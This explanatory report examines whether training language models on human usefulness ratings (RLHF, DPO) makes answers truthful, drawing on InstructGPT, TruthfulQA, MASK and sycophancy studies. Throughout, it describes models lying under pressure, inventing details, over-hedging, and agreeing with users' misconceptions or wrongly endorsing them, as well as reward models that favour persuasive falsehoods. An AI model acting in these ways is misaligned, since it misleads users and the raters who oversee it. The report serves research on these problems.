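# Whether optimising language models for user-judged usefulness produces truthful answers

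## What do useful, truthful and calibrated mean, and how do ratings train a model?

A language model writes text by predicting one word fragment after another, after training on a very large body of text. This training gives it broad knowledge but does little to teach it to answer questions well. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI therefore train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, and use similar judgements to decide which version to release. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on usefulness ratings. A usefulness rating is a person's judgement of how useful an answer is, given as a score, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Because this definition does not include truth, it is an open question whether a model trained on such ratings also gives true answers.

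### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to stop a nosebleed. Here are four things it might reply.

| Answer | True? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Sit up, lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for ten to fifteen minutes. | Yes | Yes |
| A nosebleed is bleeding from the small vessels that line the nose. | Yes | No |
| Tilt your head back. That stops the blood at its source. | No | No, though many people would rate it useful |
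| Only children get nosebleeds. | No | No |

Tilting the head back during a nosebleed sends blood down the throat and does nothing to stop the bleeding. But the advice to do so is short, confident and familiar, and most nosebleeds stop by themselves, so a person who follows it will probably think it worked and may well press thumbs-up. An answer is useful if it actually helps the person do what they were trying to do. A usefulness rating records whether someone thought it helped, and RLHF trains the model on those ratings.

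*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, defines helpful and truthful for labellers, the people a developer pays to rate answers to someone else's questions. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful one contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. For example, if a user asks why a certain politician went to jail, and she never did, replying that the reasons are unclear leaves a false belief in place. Under the labellers' instructions, the output should refute the premise instead. In this report, too, a truthful answer makes true claims and does not mislead by what it leaves out. Accuracy is narrower and easier to measure. It is the share of answers or claims that turn out correct when checked against a reference, such as an answer key.

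Honesty is a different property, which depends on whether a model's statements match what it internally treats as true. A model that absorbed the head-back advice from thousands of web pages could repeat it honestly. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if nearly everything it states is true, and "undeluded" if nearly everything it believes is true. It also points out that a system with no beliefs and no statements passes all three tests. Truthfulness alone is therefore a poor target. For example, the dictionary definition of a nosebleed in the table is true but little more useful than silence.

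*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately in 30 models dating from early 2025 or before. It treated a model's answer to neutral questions about a fact as the model's belief, provided the answer stayed consistent when the model was asked several times. It then placed the same fact in a prompt that gave the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a press statement. It counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts. Among 27 of the models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). These results show that a high accuracy score is no evidence of honesty. They don't show that scale causes lying, because the models differ in much besides size.

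Raters cannot see what a model believes, and often developers can't either, so Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty operationally undefined wherever researchers have no insight into what a system assesses to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that knows enough about its environment is truthful whenever it is honest. It would take a further argument to show the converse, that rewarding true answers produces honest models. The effect of ratings on truthfulness is easier to study, because someone can at least compare an answer with the world.

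Developers define these terms differently. In Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, "truthful" means sincerely asserting only what the model believes, which this report calls honesty.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about seventy of every hundred claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Calibration also differs from honesty. In its document, Anthropic asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has, but a model could sincerely report 90% confidence in its claims and be right about only 60% of them. Calibration is a property of many claims taken together, so a thumbs-up on a single answer cannot measure it.

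### From comparisons to a trained model

The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) credits InstructGPT with bringing RLHF to production scale, and InstructGPT's pipeline is still the easiest to follow. Before any rating, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model, before preference training, is the base model for what follows.

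The base model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people compare them. The answers differ because the model picks each word fragment partly at random. For InstructGPT, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 prompts in this stage yielded far more comparisons than prompts. According to *RewardBench* (2024), raters most commonly see two answers together and pick a winner, declare a tie or mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one.

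**Fit a reward model.** The developers then train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The link between those numbers and people's choices usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

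Turned round, this gives the reward gap as the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}.$$

If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the gap is $\ln(1.5)$, about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2. Developers train the reward model to assign as high a probability as possible to the choices the labellers made.

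Only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt matters, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the model that training should arrive at. The difference also doesn't show why labellers preferred an answer. If 60 labellers in 100 choose the head-back answer over the lean-forward one because it is quicker to read, its reward is 0.41 higher, the same as if they had chosen it for being correct.

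Reward models also fit labellers' preferences only loosely. Two InstructGPT labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had not supplied their training data about 70% of the time. That is a respectable result given how often people disagree, but a better fit to labellers' preferences brings the model closer to the truth only where the labellers preferred the more truthful answer.

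**Train against the reward, with a penalty.** The language model now writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that score well. Writing $\pi$ for the probabilities the model in training gives to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right).$$

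The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. Developers include this term because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues add that it keeps the model from producing only a handful of high-scoring replies.

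The problem the penalty guards against does occur in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chat models. One version had a win rate above 70%, the highest in the series, when scored by a reward model trained on user traffic, but engagement among real users fell. The team afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

This goal has an exact solution, at least on paper:

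$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

So the ideal trained model is the base model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. With $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.41 between two answers multiplies the odds of the favoured one over the other by 1.5. Halving $\beta$ raises the factor to 2.25. A small $\beta$ therefore means high optimisation pressure, the strength with which training or selection pushes answers towards a higher predicted score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is a mathematical study of why models come to agree with users at the expense of truth or sound judgement. It puts $\beta^{-1}$ in front of the penalty, so in its formulas a larger $\beta$ means more pressure.

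Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N therefore selects more strongly for answers that the reward model scores highly. Selection can also be part of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe work at Meta in which they sampled four answers per prompt and updated the model on the selected one.

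Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. To derive this method, Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which equals $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ plus a term that cancels in any comparison, and substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* calls DPO a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DPO still depends on the same human comparisons.

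### Who rates, and what they can see

Everything so far treats "the rater" as a single figure. In practice the ratings come from people in very different positions.

A paid labeller sees the prompt and the candidate answers, and has to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. The labeller also follows instructions, which can differ between training and evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness when rating the data used to train the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was "what we really care about". Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers were told that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only answers that were also honest. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking,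 however, and the workers often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking on them.

Some labelling tasks leave out truth by design. Nie and colleagues showed annotators a character description, the conversation so far and the latest replies, and asked which reply was more engaging, a sensible question for an entertainment product. They caution that tasks demanding factual precision may need stricter agreement among annotators than theirs did.

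Users who rate answers to their own questions know what they wanted, unlike labellers, and can sometimes test the answer, as when a programmer runs suggested code. But users normally see only one answer, and most never rate any. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of Meta's assistant can attach to messages. About 0.1% of messages had one. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them as a warm way of ending a chat. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues concluded that the resulting reward, used alone, would mainly capture positive tone.

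In a side-by-side vote, the user gets two answers to their own question and picks one. Like any user, the voter knows what the answer is for, and like a labeller, they can compare answers. If the two answers contradict each other, the voter learns that at least one is wrong, but not necessarily which.

In an A/B test, the developer assigns users at random to different versions of the model and compares what the groups do, without judging any particular answer. Nie and colleagues ran their test for seven days and measured the breadth and depth of engagement; Han and colleagues gave each version at least a million prompts and counted hearts. Each user sees only one version and may not know about the test. A false answer affects the result only if it changes behaviour during the test, for example because the user notices the error and stops coming back.

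Finally, the rater may be another model or the one being trained. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes Constitutional AI as a method in which a model critiques and revises its own outputs against written principles, and those critiques replace human comparisons as the training signal. This saves labour and makes the outcome depend on how good the principles are. Unless the developer gives an AI judge a reference or a search tool, it can check facts only against what it learned from the same sort of training as the model it is judging, so the two may well share factual mistakes.

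Developers usually mix these sources. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an overly agreeable update to its GPT-4o model. It lists some of what the company's reward signals are meant to measure: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI doesn't give its weights, but Han and colleagues give theirs. They fixed the weight on annotator-judged helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, then set the weight on predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three otherwise identical training runs. The average helpfulness score fell as the weight on predicted hearts rose. None of the three rewards measured accuracy directly, although the paper recommends separate factuality checks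 before a release.

Some tasks can be scored without relying on anyone's opinion. Shapira and colleagues contrast rewards learned from human preferences with verifiable rewards, such as a unit test for code or a program that checks a proof. If a verifiable reward favours wrong answers, someone has specified the check badly, but a learned reward can favour wrong answers even when it works as intended, because it is meant to predict what raters prefer.

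Ratings can favour truth only as far as truth affects raters' judgements. If a true answer and a false one look equally good to every rater, raters will split evenly, the reward gap will be $\ln(1) = 0$, and training will leave the odds between the two where the base model had them. If some raters spot the error, the true answer will get the higher reward. If nobody spots it and the false answer reads better, the false answer will get the higher reward, and stronger optimisation will shift the model further towards it. Whether optimising for usefulness produces truthful answers therefore depends on who the raters are, what they can check and how strongly the developer optimises the model for their ratings.

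## When does training on usefulness ratings make answers more accurate?

People usually ask a question because they want to do something with the answer, and a false answer tends to get in the way. Someone who gets the wrong train time misses the train, and code that calls a nonexistent function won't run. Users who rate an answer after trying it will therefore mark down many false ones. Labellers don't try the answers out, but they recognise some errors and have little reason to reward those. Ratings could therefore push a model towards accuracy even though raters aren't asked about it.

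By the time preference training starts, a model has usually been trained on both a popular myth and its correction, so it may need little further training to give the right answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, describes RLHF as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of GPT-3's original training, which is too little to teach a model many new facts. If that is right, raters don't have to supply knowledge, only prefer the right answer often enough for training to make it more likely.

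This is a good argument, but it holds only under certain conditions. One is that the model must already give the true answer some of the time. In its ideal form, preference training only scales the base model's probabilities up or down, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

Enough raters must also notice the error, and how many is enough depends on how attractive the false answer is to everybody else. Suppose a share $d$ of raters notice the error and always choose the true answer. Of the raters who miss it, a share $q$ prefer the false answer because it is shorter, say, or sounds more confident. The true answer then wins with probability

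$$P(\text{true wins}) = d + (1-d)(1-q),$$

which is above one half only when

$$d > 1 - \frac{1}{2q}.$$

If the two answers are equally attractive to inattentive raters ($q = 0.5$), a single rater who spots the error is enough for a majority to prefer the true answer. If 70% of inattentive raters prefer the false answer, about 29% of all raters have to spot the error. That share rises to about 44% if 90% of inattentive raters prefer the false answer.

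Suppose a base model gives the true answer 20% of the time and the false one 80% of the time, and $q$ is still 0.7. If half the raters notice the error, raters prefer the true answer in 65% of comparisons, and training with $\beta = 1$ raises its probability from 20% to about 32%. If only a fifth notice, raters prefer the true answer in 44% of comparisons, and training lowers its probability to about 16%. The same training procedure can therefore make the same model more or less accurate, depending on how many raters notice the error.

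The calculation is optimistic in assuming that everyone who notices an error votes against it, since raters asked to put other qualities first might not. Finally, the rated prompts have to include the kinds of question the model gets wrong, or questions similar enough for the training to generalise.

### What TruthfulQA measures

Much of the evidence on whether these conditions hold comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Each question is designed to draw out a false belief that some people hold. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, because the model gives it after learning from text in which people often write it. Better imitation of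 human text therefore makes these answers more likely.

Lin and colleagues' results fit that explanation. Within most model families, the larger models were less truthful, and the largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a version 60 times smaller. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better, so they weren't simply ignorant or confused by the phrasing. This gives the optimistic view some support, because it suggests that training models to imitate web text was part of the problem. Lin and colleagues suggested training on human feedback as one way to improve on it.

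TruthfulQA scores an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score. The evaluators therefore also judge whether each answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. On a sample of the questions, 94% of the answers from a human participant with internet access were true, and 87% were both true and informative. The best GPT-3 setup scored 58% and 21%. That setup used a prompt encouraging truthful answers. Changing the prompt had a large effect on the share of true answers but not on the share that were both true and informative, so the prompt mostly led GPT-3 to give uninformative answers in place of false ones. Preference training could raise truthfulness in the same way, which makes the combined score the more useful measure.

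The benchmark is also limited to general misconceptions, with no specialised fields, long answers or extended conversations, and Lin and colleagues did not collect its questions from a deployed system. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, although some of these disagreements were probably the checkers' own mistakes. Lin and colleagues also tested 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped any it consistently got right, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage in comparisons with other models. The questions target beliefs that people hold, so some raters presumably hold them too.

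### InstructGPT's gains, and a reversal

InstructGPT remains a useful test of the optimistic case because OpenAI published results for each stage of its training. In the introduction to their paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. They are more cautious in the results section, where they call the improvement small but significant and note that the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The gain was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered against GPT-3.

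In closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. On these tasks, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

Both comparisons start from GPT-3 as it was before anyone had trained it to follow instructions. But the ratings stage started from the supervised model, the version of GPT-3 that had learned to imitate contractors' answers, so the effect of the ratings is the difference between that model and the final one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives figures for all three, averaged over model sizes:

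| | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Closed-domain answers with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

On TruthfulQA, the whole improvement came from the ratings stage. Imitating the contractors had slightly lowered the score. On closed-domain tasks, imitation cut the rate of invention from 41.4% to 7.8%, and the ratings stage then more than doubled it, to 17.2% in the post and 21% in the paper. InstructGPT did invent facts about half as often as GPT-3 on these tasks, but the reduction came from imitation rather than from training on ratings.

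The ratings didn't help with unsupported details in summaries, even though these errors are the easiest to catch, since a labeller can check a summary line by line against the source text in the prompt. This counts against the view that training on usefulness ratings makes answers more accurate. One plausible reason the ratings didn't help is that labellers were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness during training. An extra detail can make a summary look more complete, and a labeller ranking up to nine answers may not check each detail against the source. Most comparisons also had only one labeller, to save money, so no second reader could catch what the first missed.

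Even in the final evaluation, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, labellers were to rate an answer higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as giving medical or legal advice. Because training and evaluation used different standards, a preference for InstructGPT in the final evaluation doesn't mean that the training ratings had rewarded truth to the same degree.

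The TruthfulQA gain is more notable given the priorities used in training. Ouyang and colleagues stress that the models became more truthful without being prompted to. But some of the gain probably reflects caution. When a prompt told the models to say "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, InstructGPT tended to be truthful and uninformative where GPT-3 would state a falsehood. The researchers had asked labellers to reward epistemic humility, and suspect this is partly why the model sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed some likely outcomes, including the pumpkin's destruction.

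InstructGPT's caution didn't help when a question had a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, and offered several more theories before conceding that no hard scientific evidence supports any of them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute such answers to a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training set. Labellers would surely have marked them down, but if this explanation is right, they rarely had the chance.

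During the ratings stage, InstructGPT also became less accurate than GPT-3 on some tests with answer keys, including translation from French and reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD and DROP. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, a later version of SQuAD and translation. Raising the penalty for moving away from the supervised model worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

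### Two studies in which truthfulness fell

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran a similar pipeline on smaller open models and got the opposite result in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used three sizes of Pythia, from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. Their preference data were about 100,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, that Anthropic gathered for its helpful and harmless assistant. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers. They then trained one copy of each with a reward model and reinforcement learning and another with direct preference optimisation, and tested the models at every stage.

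Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both methods. This is almost certainly a relative fall, as from 40% to 30%, because the same summary reports a 150% rise in a bias score that can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of the test, with four or five options, so guessing would score between 20% and 25%. Lin and colleagues had found that none of their models did significantly better than guessing on their own multiple-choice version. A model that starts close to the guessing rate has little accuracy to lose, so a 25% fall from there is weaker evidence of lost truthfulness than it may appear.

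More importantly, most of the fall came from the imitation stage. Ratings influenced that stage because crowdworkers had picked the answers the models imitated. But each chosen answer was only the better of two written by a language model, and it could still be wrong. Anthropic's researchers had not expected their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, so the dataset was not a strong test of whether ratings improve accuracy when raters catch the errors. Li and colleagues do show that a standard pipeline with a popular public dataset doesn't make small models more truthful by default.

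They also tried to trace the fall in truthfulness to particular training examples. They scored each example using influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss would change if that example counted for more. They suggest that developers could use these scores to find and remove the most damaging examples.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained on social approval, a signal further removed from usefulness. Their data were about 400,000 comments from Reddit, a discussion site where readers vote comments up or down and a comment's net score is known as karma. They counted a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to, and trained a reward model with a billion parameters to predict this. They then used it to train six language models with reinforcement learning, once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations. Reddit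 voters may be rewarding a joke, a sentiment or a well-timed insult, and nobody in this process was judging whether an answer had helped them.

Scott and Roberts write in their abstract that factuality fell in all conditions. Their TruthfulQA scores, where a number closer to zero is better, include three exceptions:

| Model | Before training | After training on ordinary chat | After training on Reddit conversations |
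|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models got worse after training on ordinary chat. After training on Reddit conversations, the Falcon and LLaMA models got worse, but all three Pythia models got better. The Pythia gains are weak evidence that training on Reddit made those models more truthful. Scott and Roberts don't explain the scale, so the size of any change is hard to interpret. Two of the improved models also ended up with scores within 0.001 of each other, though one is about fourteen times larger. This looks more like a shared change in how they respond than like both models learning the same facts.

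Scott and Roberts argue that the conflict between approval and accuracy lies in the reward itself, since truthfulness fell even when the language models never saw Reddit text. That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment did not test it by training the same models on the same chat prompts with a different reward. Some of the fall could therefore come from the reinforcement learning rather than from karma.

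The models were also tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to check whether they had forgotten what they knew. Scores fell only slightly, for example from 65.3% to 64.3% for Falcon-7B after training on ordinary chat. For the Falcon and LLaMA models, this supports the idea that training changed which answers they gave more than what they knew, which is the "unlocking" argument in reverse. The test can't show this for the Pythia models, because they scored between 20% and 25% before training, no better than guessing on four-option questions.

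### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree less when their results are compared from the same baseline. Li and colleagues measured their 25% fall from the untuned models, and most of it happened while the models were learning to imitate chosen answers. InstructGPT's score on TruthfulQA also fell at the imitation stage, from 0.224 to 0.206. Neither study therefore gives reason to think that imitating good answers makes a model more resistant to popular myths. The results differ after that stage, when InstructGPT's score doubled but the scores of Li and colleagues' smaller models did not recover.

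The test's format probably explains some of the remaining difference. InstructGPT wrote its own answers and could earn credit for declining to repeat a myth. The multiple-choice version has no option to decline, so a model gains nothing there from having learned caution.

Model size alone doesn't explain these differences, although a larger model has more knowledge for ratings to bring out, and the smallest of the three InstructGPT models was the only one that didn't improve. The middle InstructGPT model, with 6 billion parameters, became more truthful, while Llama-7B and the largest Pythia model, which are slightly bigger, became less truthful. Li and colleagues expect the same decline in larger models because earlier research did not find them inherently more trustworthy. But neither they nor Scott and Roberts tested models with more than 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak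 evidence about the much larger models behind current assistants.

The quality of the reward models explains very little of why InstructGPT did better. The model that Li and colleagues used predicted about 69% of held-out comparisons correctly, close to the 70% for InstructGPT's with new labellers, and the Reddit model classified about 71% of comments correctly. The tasks differ, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that InstructGPT did better because its reward model tracked approval more closely. However, people gave their approval under different conditions. OpenAI's contractors had passed a screening test, worked from detailed written instructions that covered truthfulness, and could put questions to the researchers in a shared chat room. Anthropic's crowdworkers had been asked to value honesty but mostly didn't check facts, and Reddit's voters had no instructions.

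This ordering fits a qualified version of the optimistic view, that ratings improve accuracy when raters care about accuracy and can judge it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the three projects also differ in their models, prompts, training methods and scoring. A cleaner experiment would use one supervised model and one set of prompts, and vary only the instructions to raters. Ouyang and colleagues say that the effect of different instructions and interfaces on a model's behaviour needs more study.

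InstructGPT's closed-domain result also shows that answers don't necessarily become more accurate when raters can check them. The labellers had the source text in front of them, but the model trained on their ratings still made up more information than the model trained only to imitate contractors' answers. Showing raters the evidence lets them catch an error, but the error lowers the answer's reward only if they look for it and give it more weight than the answer's strengths.

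## What do people reward when they rate an answer?

A true answer and a false one usually differ in other ways too. One may be longer, sound more confident, list more sources or agree with the user. Researchers can find out which of these differences decided a rater's choice in two ways. They can take thousands of existing choices, label the answers for each quality and estimate how much each quality contributed. Or they can produce answers that differ in a chosen quality and see how the ratings change. Statistical estimates draw on real choices but can confuse qualities that tend to occur together. Experiments largely avoid that problem but use artificial answers.

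### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 of the crowdworkers' comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. They asked GPT-4 which answer was more truthful, which agreed better with the user's views, which was more empathetic and so on, for 23 features in all. Each feature $\phi_i$ took the value +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then estimated a weight $\alpha_i$ for each feature:

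$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap split into one part per feature. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No feature dominated. The strongest raised an answer's probability of being preferred from 50% to about 56%, a reward gap of about 0.24. Agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Truthfulness and agreement favour the same answer when the user is right, but different answers when the user is wrong. In that second case, if the two weights were equal, they would cancel out and the choice would depend on tone, length and other features.

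The estimate for truthfulness relies on labels that GPT-4 gave without an answer key. Random labelling mistakes would make truthfulness look less important to the crowdworkers than it was, while mistakes that GPT-4 shared with them would make it look more important. Comparing the effects of agreement and truthfulness is also a little unfair, because agreement combines two overlapping labels, one for stated beliefs and one for implied beliefs, while truthfulness has only one.

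A bigger difficulty is that agreeing with the user is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to separate warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to give users' claims labels such as valid, invalid or contested, and to score how far each answer agreed with the user. The model matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

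They did this for three sets of ratings. In the first, Anthropic's crowdworkers rated answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The second comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where voters put their own questions to two anonymous models. The third, Community Alignment, comes from a project designed to capture differences in values, in which annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The gaps below are in percentage points.

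| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena voters | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, so some of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found in the same data probably comes from users who were right. This weakens the claim that people reward flattery whatever the facts. But the Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most on invalid moral claims. Their preference for agreement also grew from 7.8 points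 when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did, while the preference among Anthropic's crowdworkers shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these projects put raters in different roles, with a Chatbot Arena voter picking a personal favourite and a Community Alignment annotator perhaps judging with values more explicitly in mind. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them. Unlike the regression on Anthropic's data, the gaps also don't control for other qualities, and an answer that agrees may also be warmer or better written. Rewarding agreement could cause trouble even when the agreement is warranted, because a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general.

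Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to test what happens when the user is plainly wrong. They graded the misconceptions by difficulty, based on the probability Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. One of the easiest was that sound can travel through a vacuum, and one of the hardest was that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state (California does). For each, they prepared three replies to a user who believed it: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. They generated 4,096 versions of the agreeing reply and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

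The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a well-written reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Both corrections were true, so the difference between these results comes from the explanation and whatever else made the fuller reply more attractive.

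The researchers also showed each pair, the explained correction and the agreeing reply, to five crowdworkers without internet access. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the user in the conversation, so the agreeing reply did not flatter them. Their mistakes therefore seem to come more from failing to recognise the error than from liking to be told they are right. Each agreeing reply was the best of thousands, so the experiment tests unusually persuasive falsehoods and can't show how often raters choose false answers in ordinary use.

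Using a reward model that favours agreeable answers doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

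In a harsher test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, took 4,096 of its answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and had the reward model choose among them. It chose an answer that endorsed the misconception about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so only about 25% of the time, because the other misconceptions each had at least one true answer in the set.

### Approving of what the user did

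Many people ask assistants for advice about a quarrel or a decision, where there may be no factual claim to correct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how often 11 models told users that they had acted rightly, and how people rated such replies. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The 47% appears to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the average model at about 86%, whereas a relative increase of 47% would put it at only about 57%.

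The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models still told the poster in 51% of cases that they were not at fault.

Two experiments then tested how people respond to this approval. In one, 804 participants imagined being a user whom the forum had blamed in a dispute, and read an AI reply that either backed the user or sided with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict of their own for eight rounds with a model set up either to affirm them or not. In both, participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher for quality, or around half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again.

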